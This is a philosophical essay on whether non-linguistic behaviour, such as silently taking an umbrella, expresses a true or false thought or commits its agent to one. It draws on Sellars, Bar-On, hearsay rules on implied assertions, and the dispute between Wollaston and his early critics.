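# Whether behaviour without language can express a true or false thought, and what it commits an agent to

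## The question and the argument that only words can express a proposition

A woman looks out of her window at a dark sky. She says nothing, takes an umbrella and leaves the house. Anyone who saw her would say, because of what she did, that she thinks it will rain. Philosophers of language, mind and action disagree about whether her act expresses that thought. Some argue that only words can be true or false, so her act expresses no thought about the weather, whatever an observer may infer from it. Others reply that behaviour can express a thought, and that the thought is true or false whether or not anyone puts it into words.

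The disagreement matters because people hold one another to what they say. A speaker has made a mistake if her claim turns out false, and she is expected to explain herself if she contradicts herself. It is less clear how far this applies to someone who has only acted.

### Contents, attitudes and utterances

The woman believes that it will rain. Philosophers call what she believes a proposition. A proposition is what someone believes or says when she believes or says that something is so, and it is true or false. The encyclopedia entry *Non-Truth-Conditional Meaning* similarly describes a statement or proposition as something that people can assert and believe, and that can be assessed as true or false. Anything that can be assessed this way is truth-evaluable.

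A proposition is different from the sentence that expresses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, philosophers commonly hold that sentences in different languages express the same proposition if they translate each other, as do "Mary saw John" and "John was seen by Mary". In another of the entry's examples, "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" share the proposition that the door is shut. A speaker asserts it with the statement, asks whether it is true with the question, and tells someone to make it true with the command.

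States of mind divide in the same way, into a content and an attitude to it. The woman's believing is a state that began when she looked at the sky and may end when the clouds break up. The content of her belief is that it will rain. Her neighbour can believe this too, a forecaster can say it, and a farmer in a drought can hope for it. If the day stays dry, the woman was mistaken, but the farmer is only disappointed. To believe something is to take it to be true, so the dispute about wordless behaviour is mostly about belief.

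An utterance is a use of words, spoken, written or signed. *Assertion and Hearsay* (Lloret, 2021) uses the term for any speech or writing, following the philosopher John Searle, for whom to utter is simply to produce strings of words. Signing counts too, since signers use words. Everything else an agent does, such as fleeing, nodding or taking an umbrella, is non-linguistic behaviour.

An assertion is an act that presents a proposition as true and makes its author responsible for it. A person can say something true without asserting it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone in a windowless room who says "It's raining" to test a microphone while it happens to be raining outside. Some assertions need no words from their author. Lloret, a United States magistrate judge, gives the example of a person who nods emphatically when asked "did you shoot him?" The woman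 with the umbrella differs from both because she neither uses words nor tries to tell anyone anything.

### The objection

Reconstructed in steps, and not in the words of any one philosopher, the objection runs as follows:

(1) To express a proposition is to produce something true or false.

(2) Only utterances are true or false.

(3) An act commits its agent to a proposition, and makes her answerable for it, only if it produces something true or false.

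(4) So wordless behaviour expresses no proposition and commits its agent to none.

The opening premise takes the sentence as the model of expression. If the woman had said "It will rain", her neighbour could have answered "That's false", and it would have been clear what he was denying. If he said this as she silently reached for an umbrella, there would be nothing for "that" to refer to. She could make sense of his answer only by supposing that he had guessed what she was thinking and was disputing it.

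Premise (2) needs only the narrower claim that, among the things people *do*, only utterances are true or false. Many philosophers regard propositions as the primary bearers of truth and falsehood, and most people would call a belief true or false, but the objector need not deny either view. Even the narrower claim is open to dispute. Barker, in *Global Expressivism and the Puzzle of Truth-Apt Sentences*, argues against two views that tie truth closely to the use of language. One holds that the sentences fit to be true or false are asserted sentences, the other that they are utterances of a kind defined by certain practices of inference. He also rejects the classical view, on which such sentences represent propositions whether or not anyone asserts them. The nod is another difficulty for the premise, since a man who nods at "did you shoot him?" seems to have given a true or a false answer.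 The objector might say that the nod gets its content from the words of the question. Whether that reply covers every wordless signal is taken up in the discussion of signals made without language.

Premise (3) rests on a view of what speakers commit themselves to. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone who asserts something becomes liable to be right or wrong about it, depending on how things are, and open to the challenge "How do you know that?". A speaker who cannot meet the challenge has to withdraw the claim. Someone who throws a punch can apologise for it but cannot withdraw it in this way. The objector infers that only people who have produced something that can be true or false take on these liabilities.

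The microphone case bears on this inference because the tester says something true, yet nobody may demand that he defend it. The objection survives, since it requires only that a truth-evaluable product be necessary for commitment, not sufficient. But the case shows that a speaker is answerable for her words only if something besides truth-evaluability is present, so it is fair to ask whether this further ingredient could make an agent answerable without any words.

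The conclusion also has two parts: the woman expresses no proposition, and she commits herself to none. The first follows from what the objector says about expression and truth, while the second depends on a separate claim about commitment. A philosopher could therefore agree that taking an umbrella expresses no proposition and still hold that the woman has committed herself to one, in some sense of "commit" that does not require her to say anything.

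### The reply

The argument on the other side is shorter and begins with the state of mind:

(a) A belief has a true or false content.

(b) Behaviour that results from a belief can make it manifest.

(c) So behaviour can express a true or false thought, even if the behaviour itself is neither true nor false.

The claim about belief is usually accepted, but it has critics. Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, argues that the most basic sort of believing, which people share with other animals, does not represent situations in a way that can be true or false. On his account, attitudes to propositions require language. The American philosopher Donald Davidson had earlier argued that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. Adina Roskies has examined several versions of Davidson's argument and concludes that none gives sufficient reason to deny that such creatures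 have attitudes to propositions. Neither Hutto's objection nor Davidson's applies directly to the woman with the umbrella, because she has a language and could have said "It will rain" if anyone had asked. The objections matter for a dog that fetches its lead, and for whether the reply can extend to animals and infants.

López Campillo (2023), in *Mental expression and inner speech*, calls it "almost a truism" that both linguistic and non-linguistic behaviour express mental states. A smile can express joy, and a blush can express shame. One of his examples is picking up an umbrella, which he says can express at least the desire to keep dry. The reply treats the same movement as the expression of a belief. These readings are compatible because picking up the umbrella depends on both the belief and the desire. A woman who expected rain but was happy to get wet would leave the umbrella where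 it was, and so would a woman who hated getting wet but expected sunshine. An observer who infers the belief from the act is therefore already assuming something about what the agent wants.

The weak point, if there is one, is the step from making a belief manifest to expressing a thought. Red spots make measles manifest, but nobody thinks they express a proposition. A defender of the reply can say that a belief, unlike measles, has content, so an observer cannot identify the woman's belief without saying what she believes. An observer who learns from her act that she thinks it will rain arrives at something true or false, which is more than anyone gets from the spots alone. The objector will answer that the observer formulates this proposition and that the woman herself has put nothing forward.

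### Whether the two conclusions conflict

The two conclusions appear to conflict. One is that wordless behaviour expresses no proposition, and the other is that it can express a thought that is true or false. But "express" may not mean the same thing in both. In the objection, an agent expresses a proposition by producing something that carries it, as the sentence "It will rain" carries the proposition that it will rain. In the reply, she expresses a state of mind by showing it, and that state has a proposition as its content. On this reading, both conclusions could be true of the woman at the window, because her act shows a belief that is true or false, although the act itself is neither.

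Expressing a proposition is easy to confuse with showing that one believes it, because a sincere speaker usually does both at once. When the woman says "It will rain", her sentence has the proposition as its meaning, and her saying it shows that she believes it. If she is lying, the sentence means the same thing, but she doesn't believe it. When she silently takes the umbrella, she may show the belief without using a sentence that expresses the proposition.

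The same ambiguity arises in disputes outside the philosophy of language. Some critics of prenatal testing argue that choosing against having a disabled child expresses a disrespectful message about disabled people. In *Expressed Ableism*, Campbell and Stramondo (2022) show that this argument depends on what "express" means. If parents must be trying to communicate the message, the charge fits hardly any of them. If their choice need only be evidence of an attitude, which they may not know they have, the charge fits more of them, but still far from all, because many choose for other reasons. Campbell and Stramondo conclude that it would be better to replace talk of "expressing a message" with clearer terms.

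Clearer terms would remove part of the disagreement about the umbrella, perhaps a large part, but not the part about commitment. Both sides could agree to say that the woman showed a belief and stated nothing, and still disagree about whether she now has anything to answer for.

### What turns on the answer

If it does not rain, the woman has carried an umbrella all day for nothing, and it seems natural to say that she was wrong about the weather. The objector can agree that her belief was wrong, but he denies that her *act* was in error in the way a false forecast is, since many people carry an umbrella when it might rain without being wrong about anything.

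Inconsistency is harder to identify when it involves behaviour. Suppose that the woman, on her way out with an umbrella, tells her neighbour that it will stay dry. He would find it absurd if she added "but I don't believe that it will". She doesn't say that, but she is carrying the umbrella. If behaviour can commit an agent to a proposition, she has arguably committed herself to conflicting answers about whether it will rain. If it cannot, her words have nothing to contradict, and the neighbour can at most suspect that she doesn't mean them. The case is purer if she says nothing, takes the umbrella, and leaves her washing on the line, because any inconsistency would then be between two actions.

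People can also deceive without words. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which someone leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene so that the police will think Smith did it. Nobody has told the police anything, and in Grice's view the person who planted the handkerchief did not *mean* that Smith was the culprit. But that person deliberately gave the police a false belief. Those who think that only utterances are true or false must explain what makes this deceitful without pointing to any falsehood that the person put forward.

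An assertion can also be met with a demand for reasons. If someone announces that it will rain, it is fair to ask "How do you know?" If a woman only picks up an umbrella, the natural question is "Why are you taking that?", which asks about the act, although an honest answer will probably mention the sky. Some acts invite challenge whatever the agent had in mind. Holm (2008) says in *The expressivist objection to prenatal diagnosis* that agents control what they intend to express but do not have exclusive control over what their actions express. Someone who publicly burns another country's flag as a work of art may intend no insult, but onlookers may still, in many circumstances, have good grounds for taking it as one.

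Courts have had to settle a practical version of the question. The rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, largely because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. In the English case of *Wright v. Tatham*, Baron Parke considered a sea captain who says nothing, but inspects a ship thoroughly and then sets out across the ocean on it with his family. A lawyer might offer the captain's voyage as proof that the ship was seaworthy. *United States v. Zenni* (1980) reports that the court in *Wright* held "implied assertions" of this kind to be hearsay.

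American federal law later adopted the opposite view. Under Rule 801, printed with its advisory committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), nonverbal conduct counts as a statement only if the person intended it as an assertion. Pointing out a suspect in a line-up qualifies. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 801 Commentary*, on a state rule with the same definition, gives the example of a physician treating a patient for an illness. The treatment is evidence that he believes the patient has the illness, but it is not a statement because he does not intend to assert anything.

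The federal committee conceded that using someone's conduct to infer his belief, and his belief to infer a fact, is "arguably, in effect an assertion" of that fact. It let such evidence in anyway, reasoning that people who are not trying to assert anything are less likely to be making something up. A court can adopt this judgement about reliability without deciding whether the captain expressed a proposition. Under the federal rule he has made no statement, and his voyage is evidence about the ship only because it shows what he believed.

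## Three senses in which something expresses a thought

The verb "express" takes at least three kinds of subject. A blush expresses shame, a guest expresses her gratitude, and a sentence expresses a proposition. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars separated three such uses in his essay "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969), and later writers on expression have built on his distinction.

In the causal sense, behaviour expresses a state of mind by resulting from it, so that an observer can infer the state of mind from the behaviour. In the act sense, an agent expresses her state of mind by intentionally doing something, whether or not she is trying to communicate. In the semantic sense, a sentence or other sign expresses the proposition that is its meaning.

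In *Expression and Meaning*, Bar-On mainly uses the act and semantic senses. She treats act expression as a relation between an agent, a state of mind and the means the agent uses to express it. Someone delighted to see a friend can hug him, say "It's so great to see you", or say "I'm so glad to see you". In all three cases, the person expresses the same joy, although the first sentence is about the meeting and the second is about the speaker. Semantic expression is a relation between a sentence and its content, so it does not vary with the speaker's mood.

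Bar-On mostly sets the causal sense aside, and thinks Sellars's name for it is misleading. She associates this sense with uncontrolled facial expressions and gestures, which happen to a person, whereas she is interested in what people and animals do. But deliberate acts also result from states of mind, so both senses often apply to the same behaviour.

Parrott (2025), in *Expression, testimony, and other minds*, sets out Sellars's grammatical test for the semantic sense. One can say that a woman's utterance of "snow is white" expressed *her* thought that snow is white, or that it expressed *the* thought that snow is white. The first describes her speech act and implies that she had the thought, while the second describes what her words meant, and "meant that" can replace "expressed the thought that". It is also natural to say that the woman with the umbrella expressed her thought that it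 would rain by taking it. But it is odd to say that her taking it *meant* that it would rain, except in the sense in which dark clouds mean rain, which Grice distinguished from the meaning of words.

Bar-On also separates acts from their products. Words such as "claim", "statement" and "report", like "painting", can stand for what someone does or for what she produces by doing it. A statement can be hasty as an act and false as a product. On Bar-On's account, the person expresses the belief and the sentence expresses the proposition. When the woman says "It will rain", she produces a sentence that is true or false, but when she takes the umbrella, she produces nothing that has a meaning.

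### Four cases

| Case | Causal expression | Act expression | Semantic expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blush | Yes, of shame | No | No |
| Taking the umbrella | Yes, of the belief that it will rain | Yes on a broad view, disputed on narrower ones | No |
| Sincerely saying "It will rain" | Yes, of the same belief | Yes | Yes |
| A parrot's "It will rain" | Not of any belief about the weather | Not of any belief about the weather | Yes, if the sounds count as the English sentence |

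A blush is involuntary, so the person blushing expresses nothing in the act sense. But a blush can still reveal a belief that is true or false. A man may blush with shame because he thinks he has called his host by the wrong name, and he may be mistaken about the name. Involuntary behaviour can also become part of an act. Bar-On says that her tears express nothing in the semantic sense, but that she may be expressing her sadness by letting them roll down her cheeks.

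Unlike the woman at the window, who has the belief but produces no sentence, a parrot that has picked up "It will rain" from the radio produces the sentence without the belief. If rain follows, calling the parrot right would only be a comment on the words. Bar-On describes a different case, the grey parrot Alex, whom the researcher Irene Pepperberg taught to say "paper", "cork" and "corn", and later to ask for these things with "want". She argues that this was goal-directed and not rote mimicry. A parrot that says "want cork" to get the cork is plausibly using English words to express a desire in the act sense.

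Premise (1) equates expressing a proposition with producing something true or false. The blush and the umbrella each satisfy at least one sense of "express" without producing anything true or false, so the premise fails for the causal and act senses. It is plausible only for semantic expression, and only if restricted to declarative sentences. The question "Will it rain?" has the proposition that it will rain as part of its content, but the question is neither true nor false.

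### Reports and footprints

"It will rain" and "I believe it will rain" express different propositions. If the day stays dry, the first was false, but the second may still have been true, because it is about the speaker's belief. In conversation, though, people often say "I believe it will rain" to make a cautious forecast rather than to report what they believe.

Bar-On's *Speaking My Mind* explains this by separating expressing a state of mind from reporting it. Someone who makes an avowal, which is a spontaneous statement about her own present state of mind, directly expresses that state and does not merely report it. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person who sincerely says "I believe that P" thereby expresses her belief that P in the act sense. The sentence she produces is about herself, and it is true or false. The same words can serve as a mere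 report. Bar-On mentions a person who says "I am feeling sad" only because a therapist has convinced him that he is. Similarly, a woman who notices that she has packed her umbrella every morning this week might conclude that she must believe it will rain.

A speaker can want something from a listener and also tell him something true or false. In *Modeling Expressing on Demonstrating*, Tumulty (2011) gives the example of someone building a deck who shouts "That bolt is loose!" She wants her partner to tighten the bolt, and she is also making a claim about it. Tumulty uses the example to reply to the philosopher Joachim Schulte, who says that when he speaks of his fear he doesn't normally mean to describe it, but may want to be consoled. Schulte's view is a version of the suspicion that a remark cannot both express a state and make a claim about it.

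Taking the umbrella is more like saying "It will rain" than "I believe it will rain". The woman is acting on what she thinks the weather will be, and she need not be thinking about her own mind. So if she expresses her belief, she does so without reporting it.

Expression also differs from evidence. Parrott borrows an example from J. L. Austin in which marks on the ground are good evidence that a pig is nearby but express nothing. Footprints can even be evidence of a belief. If muddy prints lead from the window to the umbrella stand and then to the front door, a detective might work out that somebody expected rain. The prints are there partly because of that belief, but it would be strange to say that they express it. Walking to the stand was at least an action, whereas the prints are only traces of it.

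### The thought behind the words

In *Thought, consciousness, and the given* (2025), the American philosopher David Rosenthal claims that every meaningful speech act expresses a thought whose content corresponds to that of the words, and that this thought must come first. He holds that thinking can also occur without speech. By this standard, the radio-trained parrot has performed no meaningful speech act, even though its words have a meaning in English.

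Rosenthal's principle implies a different account of "I believe it will rain" from Bar-On's. The words mean that the speaker believes it will rain, so the thought they express must be that she has this belief. She reports her belief about the weather and expresses a further thought about that belief. Someone who accepts this can still explain why "It will rain" and "I believe it will rain" seem interchangeable. People are usually ready to say one whenever they are ready to say the other, although different facts would make them true.

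Rosenthal's principle runs from speech to thought, so it does not imply that whatever a thought causes expresses that thought. He says that a single internal state can cause both non-verbal behaviour and a speech act describing that behaviour's goal, which is why people can usually say what they are doing. The woman's intention to keep dry may lead her to pick up the umbrella and, if anyone asks, to say "I'm making sure I don't get wet". This makes it reasonable to credit her with the same thought whether or not anyone asks, but it leaves open whether picking up the umbrella expresses the thought or is only caused by it.

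His account also bears on the complaint that the observer, not the woman, formulates the proposition that it will rain. Rosenthal defends Sellars's story about imaginary ancestors who have thoughts and voice them without knowing that they do. They understand one another's remarks by how these fit with other remarks, behaviour and the surroundings. To explain why people speak at all, they suppose that an internal state causes a speaker to say that it's raining, and they describe that state in the only terms they have, as a state "that it's raining".

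On this view, people learn to describe thoughts by borrowing the sentences that would express them, but the borrowing does not create the thoughts or give them their content. An observer who says that the silent woman thinks it will rain is using his own sentence to describe her state of mind, just as he would be if she had spoken. So the fact that the words are his does not show that the true or false thought is his too.

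### Resulting from a belief and expressing it

Suppose the woman is so preoccupied with the coming rain that she trips on the step. Her belief helped to cause the stumble, but the stumble doesn't express it. An account of expression therefore has to require more than causation. The main proposals for what to add disagree about whether what she does with the umbrella expresses her belief.

In *Self-Expression* (2007), Mitchell Green adds the requirement, as Tumulty explains it, that expressive behaviour be designed to show the state it expresses. The design need not be intentional, since evolution can have shaped a snarl to show anger. Taking an umbrella seems to fail this requirement, because its purpose is to keep the rain off, which it would do just as well if nobody learned anything from it.

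Tumulty objects that the requirement excludes too much. Someone who crouches in fear intuitively expresses her fear, but crouching may be designed to protect her, not to show anyone that she is afraid. The objection helps those who think that taking the umbrella expresses a belief, because the umbrella is also protection. But the parallel is imperfect, because crouching is typical of frightened people whatever else they want, while what people do about rain depends on whether they mind getting wet.

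Wayne Davis argues in *Meaning, Expression, and Thought* (2003) that, roughly, a person expresses a state of mind by doing something observable that she intends as an indication of it. The woman intends only to stay dry, so on this account she doesn't express her belief. She would express it if she held up the umbrella in answer to "What's the forecast?", even though her arm might move in much the same way.

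Bar-On's test is whether the behaviour springs directly from the state. She contrasts such spontaneous behaviour with behaviour done only for some specific reason or purpose, communicative or not. Taken strictly, this counts against treating the woman's taking the umbrella as expressive, since she takes it for a specific purpose. But Bar-On also says that a small child who eagerly reaches for a teddy bear is expressing her desire for it, and Byrne (2011), in *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On's Speaking My Mind*, lists reaching for beer as a natural expression of the desire for beer. People reach for things in order to get them, so having a purpose cannot by itself stop an act from being expressive. The umbrella case may differ because the woman has to combine her belief with a desire before she has any reason to act, whereas the child's reaching comes straight from her desire.

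Bar-On also requires that expressive behaviour let a suitably attuned onlooker recognise the state immediately, whereas he has to infer it from mere evidence. A neighbour who sees the woman look up at the clouds and reach for the umbrella may recognise at once what she thinks. If he sees only the umbrella in her hand, he has to rule out that she is returning it to a friend.

On the broad definition of act expression, which requires only that an agent express her state of mind by intentionally doing something, the umbrella case arguably counts. It does not count on Green's and Davis's accounts, because both deny that the woman is expressing her belief. Neither account denies that an observer can learn what she believes from what she does, or that this belief is true or false. The core of the reply therefore still stands in a more modest form, in which the act shows a true or false thought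 without strictly expressing one.

### Whether a belief and its expression are two things

All these accounts assume that the woman's belief is more than the behaviour that expresses it. López Campillo calls such views relational. On causal versions, the belief is an internal state and taking the umbrella is one of its effects. On part-whole versions, which he says include Green's and Bar-On's, a state of mind includes some of its expressions as well as inner components such as sensations and thoughts. Bar-On compares this to a tree, which someone can see by seeing one of its branches, even though the tree is more than that branch.

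López Campillo himself defends a non-relational view, which he traces to Wittgenstein. On this view, states of mind are patterns of expressive behaviour. Tears of sadness differ in themselves from tears from an allergy, and their expressiveness does not depend on a relation to something inside the person. The umbrella, the glance at the sky and perhaps bringing in the washing would then be parts of a pattern, and the woman's belief that it will rain would simply be that pattern.

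López Campillo's main argument concerns thinking silently in words. Tom is having lunch with Mary, who is describing her holiday plans, when the sentence "I might be unemployed next summer if the company doesn't improve its revenue" crosses his mind. She can't tell what he is thinking. The next day he claims that he was planning a dinner party, and she may be able to tell that this is false, because he had looked worried and shown no interest in meeting more people. López Campillo asks how she could know. A fuel gauge is evidence of what is in the tank only because it correlates with the fuel, and to discover that correlation someone must have measured the fuel directly. If thoughts were internal states that other people could never experience directly, he argues, nobody could have discovered which looks go with which thoughts. He concludes that Mary must have had direct access to some aspect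 of Tom's thinking.

The weak step is the claim that establishing a correlation requires observing both of the things correlated. The ancestors in Sellars's story never observe a thought in anyone, but they have good reason to believe in thoughts, because thoughts explain why people say what they say. Scientists learn about many unobservable things this way. If people can learn about one another's minds this way too, Mary doesn't need direct access to Tom's thinking, and his case gives her no reason to abandon a relational view.

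Parrott keeps the belief and the behaviour distinct but makes the connection between them tighter than causation. He points out that "express" is factive in ordinary use, so if Sue is expressing her frustration with the council, she is frustrated. In his view, a merely causal account doesn't explain this, because it allows that behaviour might express a state the person is not in. Parrott proposes that an expression occurs *in virtue of* the state it expresses, and that the person's being in that state at the time is part of what makes it an expression. An observer who recognises it as an expression then has conclusive grounds for saying what is in the person's mind. If the woman is expressing her belief that it will rain, it follows that she believes it will rain, but not that her belief is true.

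Liars and actors are the obvious difficulty. Parrott discusses Richard Moran, who says that a liar expresses a belief she does not have, and Will McNeill, who says that a perfectly contented actor can express anger. Similarly, a woman who expects sunshine might carry an umbrella past her neighbour's window so that he cancels his barbecue. Parrott answers that such people only seem to express the state. He cites David Owens's argument that expressing a belief in action is one way of acting on it, which someone without the belief cannot do. For those who still want to call the pretence expressive, Parrott offers a two-part definition, on which behaviour expresses a state if it occurs in virtue of that state *or* merely seems to. He insists that pretence depends on the genuine cases. Hoverflies gain from looking like wasps only because predators can recognise wasps, and the woman can fool her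 neighbour only because people who carry umbrellas often do expect rain.

His argument from ordinary usage is not decisive, since Moran and McNeill agree that "express" has a factive sense and claim only that it also has another. But Sellars's test suggests what that other sense might be. The liar who says "It will rain" expresses *the* thought that it will rain, because that is what her sentence means, but she does not express *her* thought. The woman who is trying to ruin the barbecue uses no sentence. If she doesn't believe that it will rain, she doesn't express the thought semantically either, and has only made it look as if she believes it.

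### What separating the senses leaves in dispute

The objector need not accept that the two sides are merely using "express" in different senses. He can say that only semantic expression counts as expressing a proposition, and that anyone who says a blush or an umbrella expresses one is confusing a state of mind with its content.

He is right that the phrase "expresses a proposition" does not fit her act. Even Bar-On, a strong defender of wordless expression, says that only sentences and other signs with a content of their own express propositions, and that people express states of mind. Unlike the woman's sentence, her reaching for the umbrella stand also cannot serve as a premise in an argument. Defenders of the reply should therefore say that she expresses or shows a *belief*. They can give up the claim that her act expresses a proposition without losing anything they need.

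The senses are related, however. Bar-On thinks that semantic expression grew out of act expression. A child reaches for her teddy bear, a parent says "Teddy – you want Teddy!", and soon the child says "Teddy!" as she reaches, so that the word helps to express the desire that her reach alone expressed before. Bar-On also finds what she calls "proto-propositional" content in animal behaviour. A cowering dog shows that it is afraid and also directs attention to what it fears. If she is right, there are intermediate cases between showing a state of mind and producing something with a meaning, and some wordless behaviour may be among them. Taking an umbrella is not an obvious candidate, because the act is not designed to direct anyone's attention to the sky.

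Some of the original disagreement remains. One open question is whether an act can itself be true or false, as the English philosopher William Wollaston claimed. His critic John Clarke distinguished three readings of that claim in the eighteenth century. Another is whether behaviour shows a belief definite enough to be the belief that it *will* rain, and not merely that it might.

The distinction between the three senses does not support premise (3), that an agent is committed to something only if it has produced something true or false. The parrot is committed to nothing, even though it has produced a true or false sentence. The woman acted deliberately because of what she believes, and the objector still has to explain why producing no sentence should leave her with nothing to answer for.

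## Whether an action can itself be true or false

According to premise (2) of the objection, utterances are the only things people do that are true or false. William Wollaston (1659–1724) denied this. In *Of Moral Good and Evil* (1722), the opening section of his book *The Religion of Nature Delineated*, he claims that anyone who acts as if something is so thereby declares that it is so, as plainly as words could. If he is right, the woman who takes her umbrella has declared that it will rain, and her act is false if the day stays dry.

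The book sold well. Tilley (2013), in *Wollaston, William*, counts eight editions by 1759. But its reputation among philosophers soon faded, and a schoolmaster in Hull had found its main weaknesses within three years. In the twentieth century, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe also argued that actions can be true or false, but she meant something quite different.

### Soldiers who fire on their friends

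Wollaston defines truth as the conformity of words *or signs* to the things they express, which leaves room for deeds. He mentions shrugs, frowns and a philosopher who answered an argument by getting up and walking, but he is concerned with ordinary conduct that isn't meant to tell anyone anything. If soldiers fire on a body of men approaching them, Wollaston says, the firing declares that the men are enemies, and this declaration is false if they are friends.

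Wollaston argues that the soldiers' firing declares something false even if they have merely made a mistake. He compares it to an officer saying, just as mistakenly, that the others are enemies. The officer's sentence is false whether or not he knows it, because the words have a fixed sense, which either agrees with the facts or does not. Wollaston thinks the same is true of actions, since any spectator would have understood the firing as a declaration that the others were enemies. He argues that what can be understood has a meaning, that what has a meaning can be true or false, and that no more than this can be said of a sentence.

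Both steps in Wollaston's argument are doubtful. First, people understand many things, such as a rash, that have a meaning only in the way that dark clouds mean rain. If the day stays dry, the clouds did not mean rain after all, and anyone who thought they did misread them. Meaning of this kind is never false, and Wollaston needs a kind that can be. Second, some things with a clear meaning, such as the command "Shut the door!", are neither true nor false.

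Wollaston considers the objection that the firing itself signifies nothing, and that spectators only *infer* that the others are enemies from what they know about the business of soldiers. He answers that an act gives notice of whatever it is natural to conclude from it, and that giving notice of something is the same as signifying it. This answer proves too much, because it would make every piece of good evidence, even a muddy footprint, a kind of statement.

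For Wollaston, what an act declares can differ from what its agent believes. One of his examples is Popilius Laenas, a Roman who asked to have Cicero outlawed and to be his executioner, although Cicero had once saved his life. Wollaston says this conduct signified that Cicero was a very bad man, or had badly wronged Laenas, or at least had not saved him. Laenas knew that none of this was true, but for Wollaston it is enough that he acted as if it were, just as a liar says that something is so without believing it. Wollaston would therefore have to say that the woman who carries an umbrella only to spoil her neighbour's barbecue declares that it will rain just as much as a woman who expects a downpour.

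### Hats and sheep

Wollaston concedes that some acts get their meaning from custom. He observes that most Christians take off their hats to pray while Jews put theirs on, so covering one's head shows irreverence among Christians and reverence among Jews. The gesture is neutral in itself, and people can agree to interpret it either way. He says that such acts have in effect been adopted into a people's language. An objector could accept all of this and count such acts as words.

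The acts that matter most to Wollaston have, in his view, a natural significance that no agreement can change. In an example he takes from Virgil, a herdsman says that the sheep he is tending belong to Aegon, who committed them to his care. Aegon treats the flock as his own, and Wollaston says that no amount of torture could make this signify that it was not his. He concludes that deeds express things more strongly than words do. Words are arbitrary, and the same word can mean poverty in one language and riches in another, but deeds are thoughts "produced into act", and their relations to things are as fixed as a ratio in mathematics.

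The example does not support the distinction. A steward can put his employer's sheep in a herdsman's care, have them shorn and sell the lambs, and nobody who knew the arrangement would take him for their owner. Handling sheep this way suggests ownership only under certain customs, and customs can change. Aegon put the flock in the herdsman's care whatever the customs are, but this is a fact about what he did and not yet a proposition he declared.

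Another of Wollaston's examples shows more clearly that acts lack the definite content of statements. In the book of Genesis, Isaac tells King Abimelech that Rebecca is his sister, but the king sees the couple being intimate and concludes that she is Isaac's wife. Wollaston imagines someone objecting that she might have been his mistress. He replies that she might have been his mistress even if Isaac had *said* that she was his wife, so words would have left the same doubt. But the doubts are different. If Isaac had said "She is my wife", the king might have wondered whether it was true, but not what Isaac was claiming. When he merely sees them together, it is unclear whether there is any claim that she is a wife rather than a mistress. Abimelech was right to trust what he saw over what Isaac had told him, since people's conduct is often better evidence than their testimony, but that doesn't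 make conduct a more exact form of testimony.

### The claim about meaning and the claim about morality

Wollaston wanted his account of actions to support a theory of right and wrong. He argued that no act that denies a truth can be right. For example, a thief treats another man's goods as his own, and so denies whose they are. Someone who breaks a promise acts as if he had never made it. Tilley (2012), in *Wollaston's Early Critics*, separates the claim that actions, like sentences, signify true or false propositions from the claim that an act is necessarily wrong if and only if it signifies a falsehood.

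The claim about morality depends on the claim about meaning, but the claim about meaning could be true even if the claim about morality were false. Even if the soldiers' firing did express a falsehood, they might have had every reason to believe it and done nothing wrong. Thomas Bott, a clergyman who published a pamphlet against Wollaston in 1725, argued that someone can also do wrong while saying something true. Suppose a man thinks his pen is three inches long and, in order to deceive, says that it is four. If the pen really is four inches long, he has told the truth, yet he is as guilty as if he hadn't. As Tilley reconstructs the argument, it suggests that even a lie isn't wrong because of the falsehood in it, so it would be surprising if other wrongs were. An anonymous defender of Wollaston answered that the liar's words also signify, falsely, that he *believes* the pen to be four inches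 long. Both sides accept that speech can be true or false and disagree only about why lying is wrong, so their dispute doesn't help settle whether an action such as carrying an umbrella can be true or false.

The moral theory did, however, influence the meanings that Wollaston found in particular acts. He needed every wrong act to deny some truth, and he had no independent way of working out which. He says that a person who gives nothing to a particular beggar does not deny that the man is poor, just as a person who doesn't shave a man does not deny that he has a squalid beard. But a man of means who never gives anything to the poor does deny that their condition is what it is. Wollaston admits that with omissions "more latitude must be allowed". It is hard to see why a series of refusals would state something false about poverty when a single refusal states nothing about it, except that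 only the series strikes him as wrong.

### Clarke's three readings

The schoolmaster John Clarke attacked the theory in *An Examination of the Notion of Moral Good and Evil* (1725). He considers three possible meanings of the claim that people deny truths by their actions: the agent may intend to convey a proposition, the act itself may signify one whatever the agent intends, or an observer may infer one from what he sees.

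Clarke thinks that, strictly speaking, only agents affirm or deny things, not words or deeds on their own. To affirm something, a person must intend to convey a proposition in his own mind to the minds of others. If someone who knows no Greek pronounces a Greek sentence meaning that there is no God, he hasn't denied that God exists. Clarke applies the same test to deeds. A nation that fears invasion appoints people to light beacons when the enemy arrives. If they light the beacons, they affirm that the enemy has come, and they affirm it falsely if he has not. If people who have never heard of the arrangement light the same beacons, they affirm nothing, even though everyone who sees the fires will draw the same conclusion.

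This example counts more strongly against premise (2) than anything in Wollaston. Lighting a beacon is not a use of words, yet even Wollaston's sharpest critic allowed that someone can affirm a truth or a falsehood by doing it. The objector can still say that an agreed signal is a substitute for words. But the critic's concession does not cover the umbrella, or most of Wollaston's cases, in which the agent has no message to convey. Clarke's example is a robber who demands a traveller's money at pistol-point. Wollaston would say that the robber denies that the money is the traveller's. According to Clarke, the robber only wants the money and "never so much as dreams" of denying this.

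The robber is also a problem for the view that the act itself signifies something. Clarke points out that people do not usually claim their own property by violence, while robbers often use violence to take what belongs to others. If holding up a traveller has a natural meaning, then, it is that the money is *not* the robber's, which is true. Similarly, Wollaston's theory implies that a man who sleeps with his neighbour's wife affirms that she is his own, but his secrecy suggests that she is not.

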